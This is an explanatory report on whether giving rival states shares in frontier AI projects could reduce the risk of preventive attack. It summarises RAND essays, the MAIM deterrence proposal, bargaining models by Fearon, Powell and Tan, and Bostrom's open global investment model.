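# Shared ownership of frontier AI and the risk of preventive attack between rival states

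## Why a state might attack a rival's AI project, and what a shared stake is meant to change

Shared ownership of frontier AI is an idea from AI governance in which rival states would each hold part of a common AI project, or part of one another's projects, so that none of them would gain by wrecking a project they share. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the projects that build them. In 2026 most of those projects belong to companies in the United States and China. Shared ownership is meant to address the worry that if one country's project looks likely to make that country far stronger than everyone else, the others may use force to stop it while they still can.

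Rivals have shared valuable and dangerous things before. France and West Germany pooled their coal and steel, pairs of governments have split the income from seabeds that both claimed, and foreign investors have owned canals and oil fields. Some of these arrangements outlived the quarrel that produced them, and others ended when a government seized the assets. AI adds a difficulty because states would agree on the shares before advanced AI changed the balance of power between them, and the shares would have to keep their value afterwards.

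### Preventive attack, pre-emption, sabotage and racing

In a preventive attack, a state uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, such as bombing missiles that crews are already fuelling, responds to an assault that leaders think is imminent. Bombing a rival's half-built data centre would be preventive if the attacker feared what the rival could do in five years with the AI it means to train there.

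*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five essays on these dangers, commissioned by the American research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre for global affairs at the University of Pennsylvania. In one of them Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, notes that pre-emptive war may be lawful, while merely preventive war usually is not. He uses "preventive attack" loosely, to cover cyberattacks and similar means as well as armed force. The targets could be laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves, or the people who build and fund them. The means range from long-range missiles to assassination and information warfare, and nearly all of them have been used against states that were developing nuclear weapons.

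Sabotage is damage short of open war, and the attacker can often deny it. It matters whether the victim can trace it. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, as Mueller says, but corrupted software might never be traced to its author. Attacks on AI infrastructure can also have motives other than prevention. Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 as part of its war with the United States, and may have done so without any fear of future AI.

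Racing means speeding up one's own project to finish before the rival, usually by accepting more risk. Miles Brundage, another of the essayists, thinks the pressure to race already makes companies cut corners on safety. The same fear can lead a state to race or to attack, and racing can provoke an attack because a faster leader leaves its rival less time to decide whether to strike.

The competitors are usually trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Definitions vary, and Mueller's also requires the AI to be able to improve itself without human help. In 2025, he did not expect AGI by that definition before the 2030s.

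### The reason to act first

The most extreme fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way against all other states and to keep that ability. Mueller lists several ways that advocates of AGI have suggested it might provide this advantage: offensive weapons that nobody can defend against, a defence that stops even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, or tools for manipulating another country's politics.

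Suppose the leaders of a trailing state believe some of this. They can still hurt the leading state today, so it has reason to treat them with care, but in a few years they may be unable to. The leading state could offer to share the gains and leave the trailing state alone if it is allowed to finish its project. Both sides would prefer that to a war. But once the leading state has finished, nothing holds it to the offer, and the trailing state can see this in advance. Even if the offer is sincere, a later government may drop it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which one side rejects a deal that would suit both today because the other will later be able and tempted to break it. *Preventive War*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, describes the choice as one between fighting a destructive war now to get good terms and keeping the peace but having to accept worse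 terms later.

A state might attack a rival even if the rival would not become dominant. A small shift in relative strength can prompt an attack if it carries the rival over a threshold, and the usual example is acquiring nuclear weapons. On one reading of 1914, German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise, even though Russia had no prospect of ruling the world.

The case for an American race to superintelligence usually rests on the assumptions that the technology would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if these assumptions hold, racing also raises the risk of war between great powers, because each state has a strong reason to stop its rival from gaining that advantage.

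James Fearon, the political scientist whose 1995 article gave the commitment problem its standard form, argues in his contribution to the RAND essays that a state with nuclear weapons could lose the AI race and remain very hard to conquer or coerce. He thinks AGI is unlikely to give any state high confidence that it could destroy a well-designed nuclear force in one strike. Submarines and mobile launchers can hide, nobody can rehearse such a strike realistically, and a state facing a perfect missile shield would turn to smuggled bombs or undersea drones. This argument applies only to states with a secure nuclear arsenal. Fearon is less sure about conventional war. A state that could find all of its rival's cyber weapons and also disable its command systems might gain a great deal in the short run, but he does not know whether that is realistic.

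Mueller accepts that AI's military effects may fall short of the claims made for it, but argues that leaders act on what they believe. The prospect of a first strike can frighten a government into acting even if the strike is technically unrealistic. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when each side guesses at the other's progress, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. On either view, a remedy has to influence leaders who are frightened and badly informed.

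### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this fear to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after and modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

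*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state trying to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) alone endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. Success could give it what the paper calls a strategic monopoly on power, and failure could produce a system that nobody controls. The paper therefore expects rivals to interfere before the project finishes. They can start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally strike the data centres with missiles. The paper argues that because sabotage is fairly easy and data centres are hard to hide, any government can foresee that a bid for dominance would fail, and so should not make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think it already describes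 the position of the AI powers, and they want governments to make it explicit and stable.

The threat of sabotage is believable, which is part of the problem, because a state that is behind in the race has less to lose from an exchange of sabotage than the leader has. Mueller compares such an exchange to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen, citing *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary on MAIM that he wrote with two RAND colleagues. The prospect of retaliation in kind would then not deter the trailing state, and MAIM would need some other way to limit sabotage to projects that really are bids for dominance. A stable threat also needs a line that both sides can see, and outsiders will struggle to tell how close a project is to crossing it.

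MAIM also assumes that the trailing state shares its view of superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats this as an open question about China. It expects Beijing to follow American work closely, but notes that influential people in China seem more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence.

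Other critics prefer lowering the stakes to making threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to attack and to develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could withstand a rival's lead and would have less need to prevent one.

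### How likely an attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most systematic attempt to assess the danger. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. It examines how AGI would affect international stability if it were developed, without trying to settle whether it will be.

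Their framework has four variables. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, quotes them from the later version of the study:

- the character of the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is.

According to the study, a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. This implies that an attack is least likely when leaders expect a slow or modest shift, or a lead that others will soon close, when attacking would gain little time and do the attacker great harm, and when they see some prospect of living with the rival.

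Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This judgement rests on their framework and can't be checked against past AGI races, because there have been none. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

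Most discussion of preventive attack, including the MAIM proposal, is about the trailing state attacking the leading one. If the larger risk is that the winner attacks the runner-up to stop it from catching up, then giving the runner-up a share in the winner's project addresses only the smaller risk. To restrain the winner, the runner-up would have to hold something the winner could not accept losing.

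### What a stake is meant to change

Hendrycks and his co-authors briefly dismiss an international consortium, while Mueller discusses joint arrangements at more length. Besides defense and threats against attackers, he describes a strategy of reassurance and reward, which makes leaving a rival's AI project alone look better than attacking it. His examples include collaborative AI development between American and Chinese firms. He expects this strategy to be more promising with other countries than between the United States and China, at least in the near term.

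The shared-stake argument is a stronger version of that strategy. Call the state on whose territory and under whose law the project sits the host, and a state that holds a stake without hosting it a partner. The argument then goes:

1. If the project succeeds, the partner receives part of what it produces.
2. An attack would destroy or delay the project, and would probably cost the partner its claim as well. The attacker would be burning its own future income on top of whatever retaliation followed.
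3. If the partner holds back and the host wins the race, the partner still has its share, so defeat is less than total.
4. Attack has become more expensive and defeat less frightening, so the partner has less reason to strike, and less reason to race with a project of its own.

Steps 2 and 3 hold under different conditions. A dividend makes an attack more expensive for almost any partner, but it makes defeat less frightening only if the partner feared being poorer. Leaders who expect the winner to dictate their foreign policy or remove them will get little comfort from a payment the winner can stop. Much of the disagreement over shared ownership is about which of these fears drives governments.

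It also depends on what the partner holds. A stake has four parts, and a state can have any of them without the others. *Benefits* are a claim on the project's income or its other products, such as medicines or computing services. *Votes* give a say in decisions, such as whether to train a more powerful model or allow a military use. *Custody* is physical possession of chips, a data centre, or a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. *Access* is the ability to use the technology and, at its fullest, to study and reproduce it.

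Step 2 depends almost entirely on benefits. Votes affect the fear of domination, and Mueller suggests, unexpectedly, that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing if the other members seemed likely to moderate American ambitions. Custody can turn an asset into what economists call a hostage, something valuable that one party places within another's reach and loses if it breaks its word. Of the four parts, custody is the most likely to restrain a winner as well as a loser. Access reduces the power shift itself, because the partner grows stronger along with the host. It also has the clearest drawback. Mueller warns that sharing technology may ease a rival's suspicions but tends to increase the rival's capacity to attack.

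Some of this restraint may already exist without a treaty. Mueller raises the possibility that China prefers to be a "fast follower", letting American firms develop the technology first and then putting the results to better use. A country with that plan would want American laboratories intact, because it would rely on espionage to get access to their work. But the United States has every reason to cut off that access, which is one way it differs from a shared stake.

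### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the US and China started a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. None of this is joint ownership, because it gives neither country benefits, votes, custody or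 access in the other's projects. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Trump does not want to share the American lead, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, and the experts VOA interviewed did not expect the two sides even to discuss technological cooperation.

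### Three doubts

Any stake would be at risk of expropriation, in which the host takes a partner's property or rights. A host can seize them outright or take them gradually through taxes, rules and forced sales. The economist Raymond Vernon described the gradual form as an obsolescing bargain, in which a foreign investor has strong bargaining power before it builds a mine, but much less once its money is sunk in the host's territory. A partner that has paid for data centres in another country would be in the same position.

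Control would also be unequal. The host has the police, the courts and most likely the engineers, so a partner with a third of the votes may still be unable to make the host comply with a decision. How much that matters depends on what the partner could get without the joint project. A partner with a weak AI industry has to take what it is given. One with a strong industry can threaten to leave, but it is also best placed to keep racing through a parallel project of its own.

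The most serious doubt about shared ownership is whether it would survive a rapid power shift, a change in relative strength large and fast enough to alter what each side can get by force. Mueller observes that rewards, like threats, have a credibility problem, and that they work best when the benefits keep flowing but depend on continued good behaviour. That requires each side to remain able to punish the other. If AI gave the host a decisive strategic advantage, the partner would lose that ability, and its shares would be worth only what the host chose to pay on them. The shift that makes a preventive attack tempting would then also leave the partner's stake without any secure value. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons keep the losing state safe, the partner could still defend its share, but it would also have had less reason to attack. Shared ownership has most to offer between these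 two cases, where the shift is large enough to frighten a rival but slow or limited enough to leave it some means of enforcing the deal.

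## When a stake is enough: models of attack, racing and sharing

A shared stake is a kind of peace settlement. Political scientists and economists have long studied why such settlements fail even when both sides would gain from them, and their models show fairly precisely what a stake would have to do to keep the peace.

### Why states fight over things they could divide

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because both sides know in advance that fighting will destroy something, both should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it expects to win and avoids the destruction. In his example, two states are dividing $100. War would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning all of it, so it is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20). Both would do better with any of the many splits that give each more than $30.

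The same arithmetic suggests that the stake a partner would need in an AI project depends on what the partner could get by force. If it had only a 30 percent chance of winning, war would be worth $10 to it, and it should settle for a much smaller stake.

Leaders can still miss a deal that both would prefer, partly because each side knows things about its own strength that it cannot safely reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if his side attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a bare claim and the details would have given away its plans. Similarly, a government that proved its AI model could disable a rival's networks would also show the rival what to repair. A stake that includes votes or access might help,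 since the partner's own officials would see the project from inside.

The prize may also be impossible to divide, since world supremacy looks like something that one state has and the others lack. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, answers that states could still avoid the losses of fighting by holding a lottery with the same odds as a war. They don't because the loser could refuse to accept the result, so he concludes that an indivisible prize is another case of the commitment problem.

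### What a large, fast shift in power does to a deal

Fearon turns the commitment problem into a calculation by letting the odds of winning change over time. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the other state accepts it or fights. The best offer the declining state can get today is everything at stake in the current period, followed by the worst terms it would still accept without fighting. It does better to attack if

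δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war before and after it grows stronger, c is the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the next period compared with this one. Put roughly, the declining state attacks when it expects to lose a lot of strength and the war would cost it little by comparison.

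The two states in this model agree about who would win, neither is lying or greedy, and the declining state need not expect to be attacked. Fearon applies the model to 1914, when Russia might have wished to promise not to push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary. He thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making, because a stronger Russia would have pushed harder whatever it had promised.

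Powell shows that the same thing happens in several kinds of conflict. At any moment the weaker but rising state can buy peace with what it can hand over now plus what it can credibly promise for later. It can't credibly promise so much that it would do better by fighting once it is strong. If the power shift in a single period is larger than the amount that peace saves, no credible offer is big enough. In the simplest version, with states that care a great deal about the future, the declining state attacks if

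Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a jump of more than 11 percentage points is enough to cause one. If it would destroy a fifth, the jump has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half, no jump is large enough, because a chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 points. This is the formal version of the point that nuclear weapons reduce the reason for preventive attack.

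A growing state can stop paying the other once it is strong enough not to need the other's goodwill. If it grows over thirty years, it can make many payments before then, but if it grows almost overnight, it has little time to pay.

Powell's reasoning also limits the stake a host can credibly promise. Suppose that after AGI arrives the host would win a war with 90 percent probability, and that war would destroy a fifth of the prize. The host could then expect to secure 72 percent by force (0.9 times 0.8), so it can't credibly promise the partner more than the remaining 28 percent. If the host dictates the terms, the partner may have to settle for the 8 percent it could expect from fighting. Even a host certain to win could have reason to give up as much as a fifth, because war would destroy that much. A treaty can set any share, but after the shift the partner's share is secure only up to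 what the host would expect to lose by fighting for it. If AI let the host conquer or coerce its partner with almost no expected loss, the secure share would be close to zero.

Fearon mentions that a rising state may want to avoid an attack by transferring or limiting some of the sources of its new power. European states did something similar under the old practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Of the four parts of a stake, access and custody transfer sources of power in this way, but benefits do not.

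Such transfers carry their own danger, because whatever strengthens the partner weakens the host's position in every later negotiation. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that affects who would win a war. The two sides never fight if each concession shifts the odds only slightly, but they may if one concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts them abruptly. Powell finds that fighting requires a fairly large shift, at least d/(1 − d) in the notation above. In a shared AI project, gradually giving a partner more computing time would be a series of small concessions, but handing over a complete copy of the strongest model's weights would be much more like giving up the mountain pass.

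Powell describes two other causes of war that a stake would affect in different ways. The first is the cost of staying ready. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of keeping ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. He seems to have thought the United States could deter an attack, but to have worried about paying to do so forever. A state that can barely afford its own AI race might attack for the same reason. A stake that let it wind down that race would remove the motive, even if the dividend were small.

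The second is domestic. A leader may choose war because winning would improve his chances of staying in power, even though the country would do better with a settlement. A dividend paid to the national treasury does little for such a leader. The other models in this section don't cover this case because they treat each state or firm as a single decision-maker.

### How much trust a share replaces

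Neither Fearon nor Powell gives the weaker side a contractual claim on the stronger side's winnings, but the model below does. It is this report's own illustration, not taken from a published source, and is kept as simple as possible.

A partner is watching a host's AI project and can attack now or wait. An attack costs c and restores the status quo. If the partner waits, the project succeeds, and there is a probability q that the host keeps its word. In that case the partner receives a share s of a prize worth V. If the host breaks its word, the partner gets no share and suffers a loss L, which might mean coercion or worse. Waiting is therefore worth qsV − (1 − q)L, attacking is worth −c, and the partner waits if

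q ≥ (L − c)/(L + sV)

The right-hand side is the trust the partner needs. If attacking would be worse for the partner than the loss it fears, the partner waits even without a stake. The examples below assume that attacking has only small downsides for the partner, which is plausible. Katzke and Futerman think a government might expect to contain a limited cyber or conventional strike on a rival's AI infrastructure without provoking full nuclear retaliation.

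| Assumptions (c = 20 throughout) | Trust needed with no share | With a 20% share | With a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss 100, prize 100 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Loss 1,000, prize 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Loss 1,000, prize 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Loss 100, prize 100, attack works half the time | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the first row, a partner that is 70 percent sure of the host would attack without a share but wait with a 20 percent share. In the second row, the stakes are ten times larger but the cost of attacking is the same, and a partner with a 20 percent share needs more trust than it needed in the first row with no share. The host would have to offer about 47 percent to bring the required trust back down to 0.67. This matters for AI because the people who most want shared ownership tend to expect the largest stakes.

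The third row describes a government that fears domination far more than it values money, so even a half share of the prize hardly changes the result. A share multiplies the trust needed by L/(L + sV), so it works well only when the prize is large compared with the fear.

In the last row, the attack can fail. If it works with probability a, and a failed attack leaves the partner with both the cost and the full loss, the partner waits if q is at least (aL − c)/(L + sV). If the attack works only half the time, even a partner with no share will wait at a trust of 0.30. A strike that only delays the project is also less attractive, because the partner gains some time and then faces the same choice again.

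Making attacks more expensive or less reliable can therefore do more than a generous dividend. With the numbers in the first row, raising the cost of attack from 20 to 40 lowers the required trust to 0.60, the same reduction a one-third share would give. This supports the RAND proposals to make AI infrastructure harder to attack, at least as a complement to shares. It isn't an argument against shares, because protecting infrastructure doesn't stop the host from abusing its success.

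### Why a larger share tempts the host

So far q has been a number that the partner simply believes. The host has its own calculation. Breaking its word saves it the partner's share, sV, and may bring a further gain from dominating the partner, g. The host keeps its word only if what it would forfeit by breaking it, h, is at least as large:

h ≥ sV + g

A larger share therefore reassures the partner but also tempts the host to withhold it. If the prize is worth 100, the host gains 20 by withholding a 20 percent share and 50 by withholding a 50 percent share. A partner that sees this will trust the host less as the partner's share rises.

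Together, the two effects can make a bigger stake less safe than a smaller one. In the first row of the table, suppose g is 45 and the partner doesn't know how much the host stands to forfeit, so it treats any amount from 0 to 200 as equally likely. It would then put the chance that the host behaves well at 0.78 if it had no share, 0.68 if it had a fifth and 0.525 if it had half. With a fifth, it trusts the host just enough to wait. It attacks with no share, and also with half, where the chance falls just short of the required 0.533. The margins are thin, and other numbers would change them.

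Raising h has no such drawback. This forfeit might consist of trade the host would lose, a reputation it needs with other countries, or damage the partner could still do. Putting assets in escrow and sending costly signals can also raise h or show that it is already high. The partner cares about what h will be after the project succeeds, much as trade-expectations theory links the choice for war to the trade that leaders expect in future. If AGI halved the most that the host could forfeit, from 200 to 100, the partner's trust at a one-fifth share would drop from 0.68 to 0.35, and it would attack now even though the contract was unchanged.

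### Sharing the prize to slow deployment

The most detailed case for prize-sharing in the AI literature concerns a race to deploy AGI, not preventive attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states that are each deciding when to deploy. Waiting gives time for safety research, but the first to deploy wins the prize. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both states suffer the catastrophe.

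Let p now be the chance that deployment is safe, V the value of the AGI, D the cost of a catastrophe to each state, I the cost of the investment, and S the share of the prize that goes to the state that didn't deploy. The first state to deploy gets

(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

and the other gets

SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. As a result, a state rushes to deploy once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p), a threshold that doesn't depend on D, the size of the catastrophe.

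Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. When the other side can retaliate, a state that refrains from a first strike survives, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. In his game, refraining from deploying AGI does not protect a state, because its rival deploys instead and exposes it to the same disaster.

With p = 0.8, D = 100, I = 10 and the winner taking everything, the states rush to deploy as soon as the AGI is worth 12.5. The winner would break even only at 37.5, counting its own risk of catastrophe, and a planner who counted the harm to both states would wait until 62.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, each state deploys although it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by coming second. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as D rises.

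Sharing the prize closes it. As the follower's share approaches one half, there is less and less to gain from being first. Tan finds that the rush to deploy disappears up to the planner's threshold if the share is at least

S* = (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D)

With the numbers above, S* is 20/50, or 0.4. At that share, the threshold for rushing rises from 12.5 to 62.5. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 instead of 100, S* rises to about 0.49. S* never exceeds one half, but it comes close when the catastrophe is serious, so a token dividend for the losing state would not be enough.

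The cancellation depends on both states thinking that the risk is the same whoever deploys. Tan relaxes this by letting each state believe that its own safety work is better than its rival's. Deploying first then seems safer than letting the rival do it, and the threshold falls. If D is still 100 and I is 10, the winner again takes everything, and a state thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, the threshold falls to zero, so the state would deploy however little the AGI was worth. Tan doesn't combine this case with prize-sharing, but under his payoffs the state would still prefer to go first at any positive value of V, even if the prize were split equally. A share of the prize doesn't address the worry that the other side will be careless, but a vote on whether to deploy might.

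Another reason for caution in applying Tan's result to preventive attack is that neither state in his game can attack the other. They can only deploy or wait. If a trailing state could destroy the leader's project, a successful strike would also remove the danger of that project causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe, which cancels out in Tan's game, would then count in favour of striking, so a more dangerous technology would make attack more attractive at any given share.

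Second, he assumes that the winner will pay under a windfall clause, which he describes as a treaty mechanism that redistributes the gains from AGI afterwards. Nothing in the game makes the winner comply, and he also assumes that the first state to achieve AGI gains complete dominance over the second. On Powell's account of credible promises, a promise by such a winner to pay 40 percent would be very hard to believe.

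Tan is more careful about enforcement in his other remedy, a large deposit that a state would place with an independent custodian before deploying. The state would lose the deposit if it deployed without safety certification. He admits that the ideal deposit, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, is more than anyone could pay. The form is still right, because the winner has already handed over the money before it wins.

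### Who makes the leader keep sharing?

In other models of the race, the trailing state gets something even without a treaty. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose once, at the same time, between normal development and accelerated development that neglects safety. Exactly one of them gets AGI and receives a payoff A. The other receives a smaller benefit B as the technology spreads and its economy adopts it. The countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks of acceleration. If the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes easier to sustain.

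In the model of Abraham and colleagues, B is whatever the second country gains by using AGI that somebody else developed. It resembles what a fast follower hopes to gain, and it requires no formal share, so there is no transfer to enforce. A stake is meant to add to B and take from A, which would make coming first less valuable. They do not study such a transfer, and a promise to make one would be as open to doubt as any other.

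In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) represent the size of the winner's advantage as a variable from 0 to 1 and ask when two states would both choose to pause work on superintelligence. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a lower cost of losing control of the AI is enough to make a mutual pause stable. This supports the general idea of narrowing the gap between first and second place. But their model takes the gap as given, as RAND's does with B, and they don't say who would narrow it.

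They also find a case in which the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why paying the trailing state to stop becomes difficult as soon as the payments have to continue.

In a draft they call preliminary, Stafford and Trager study a leader that offers a laggard something in return for giving up a dangerous line of research. Cash is a poor choice. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard can no longer catch up, and the laggard, foreseeing this, refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

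Sharing technology avoids both problems. The leader gives the laggard some of its other discoveries, which keep the laggard close enough behind to start racing again. The laggard enforces the deal itself by threatening to race if the leader stops sharing. The two sides also avoid duplicating research, and the laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested, so it need not repeat the leader's mistakes. Stafford and Trager report that such deals can survive even if neither side can fully check on the other.

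The outcome depends partly on how far apart the two sides are. Where early AI advances bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. Where these benefits are larger and the first to reach transformative AI wins a great deal, the leader makes a deal only if the laggard is close enough to force one. In some cases the gap must be neither too large nor too small.

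Stafford and Trager's historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear technology and those countries agree not to build nuclear weapons. Of about 40 countries able to build them, nine have done so. Stafford and Trager accept that alliances also explain this restraint, and that some experts believe civilian assistance has spread weapons technology. Sharing AI could carry a similar risk, since harmless discoveries may be harder to separate from dangerous ones than reactors are from bombs.

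A shared-ownership stake that gives only a claim on profits is the kind of deal that Stafford and Trager expect to fail. A stake that includes access to the technology has some chance of enforcing itself, because it preserves the partner's outside option. It is also harder for the host to accept, because the host has to keep strengthening a rival it would prefer to be weaker.

A threat to race again can support restraint without any sharing. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, and in between either outcome is possible. The disaster matters here because a leading firm that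 pauses stops pushing the frontier and so lowers the risk. It doesn't matter in Tan's game, where the rival will deploy anyway.

Which assumption fits the United States and China better depends on how close they are and how well each can see the other. A pause by the leader reduces the danger for a while if the rival is months behind, but Tan's assumption is more accurate if the rival is days behind. Fudenberg and Koh, who model firms, think their results might apply to competition between the two countries. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. That is a reason to want partners inside a project, where they could see its progress.

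They mention proposals to uphold cooperation by threatening to sabotage data centres, but their own model contains no such threat. A partner can punish a cheat by racing again only if it still has the chips, staff and models to do so. It can sabotage a host with much less, as long as the host hasn't learned to prevent it. A weak partner might therefore have to rely on sabotage to protect its shares, even though shared ownership is meant to make sabotage unnecessary.

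Both threats fail once one side has a decisive weapon. Fearon compares the worst case to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who can each shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. Tit-for-tat needs a next round, and there is none once the leader has won the race. A technology-sharing stake can keep the peace on the way to AGI, but it can do so afterwards only if the partner has already received enough of the technology to remain dangerous or to make domination not worthwhile.

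## Letting rivals buy shares in an AI company: Bostrom's open global investment proposal

The simplest way to give a rival state a stake in an AI company is to sell it shares. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that publicly traded companies should develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere should be able to buy their shares, including governments the host country regards as rivals. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher best known for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By AGI he means AI capable enough to have profound effects on the economy, jobs and national security.

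Bostrom thinks the world already roughly follows the open global investment model, since private companies with many outside owners build the strongest systems. He does not claim much conviction about the proposal. He wrote it up so that people could compare it with plans for a state-run "Manhattan Project" or a new international laboratory.

### The company and its shares

In the fullest version, a single American company, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, lists on the stock market. Individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) buy shares. Rival governments could buy them too, perhaps up to a high limit such as 20 percent per country. The US government could still ban unsafe products, halt the training of stronger models and vet staff. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell, and the company would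 put many of its data centres abroad, as far as security allowed. Another version has several competing AGI companies, and Bostrom does not choose between the two.

The company could separate profit from control by issuing classes of shares with different voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. The other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders might receive class C shares.

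Bostrom does not say how many shares of each class there would be. Suppose class A makes up 90 percent of the shares, class B 9 percent and class C 1 percent, and every share earns the same profit. Each 100 shares then carry 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes.

| Holding | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's 20% of all shares, all in class A | 20% | 1.7% |
| Every class A share | 90% | 7.6% |
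| Every class B share | 9% | 7.6% |
| A tenth of the class C shares | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Every class C share | 1% | 84.7% |

A rival entitled to 20 percent of the profits would have the same number of votes as an investor who held 2 percent of the class C shares and was entitled to 0.02 percent of the profits.

Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be spread widely, and the rival would fare better under other numbers. But he also suggests that Washington could offer countries the right to buy class C shares in return for helping to restrict exports of AI chips to its geopolitical rivals. The most powerful shares would then go to governments helping to hold the rival back.

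### Why Bostrom expects less hostility

Bostrom's main argument is that a rival government gets nothing if a secret national project or a closely held private company succeeds, whereas open investment gives it a share of the profits and some say in decisions. It then has an alternative to racing at any cost or to "desperate acts of sabotage". Wealthy and influential people in the rival country could also buy shares, and would then lose money if their government attacked. This partly addresses the problem of a leader who gains personally from a war that harms the country, but only if the government lets its officials and business owners hold foreign shares.

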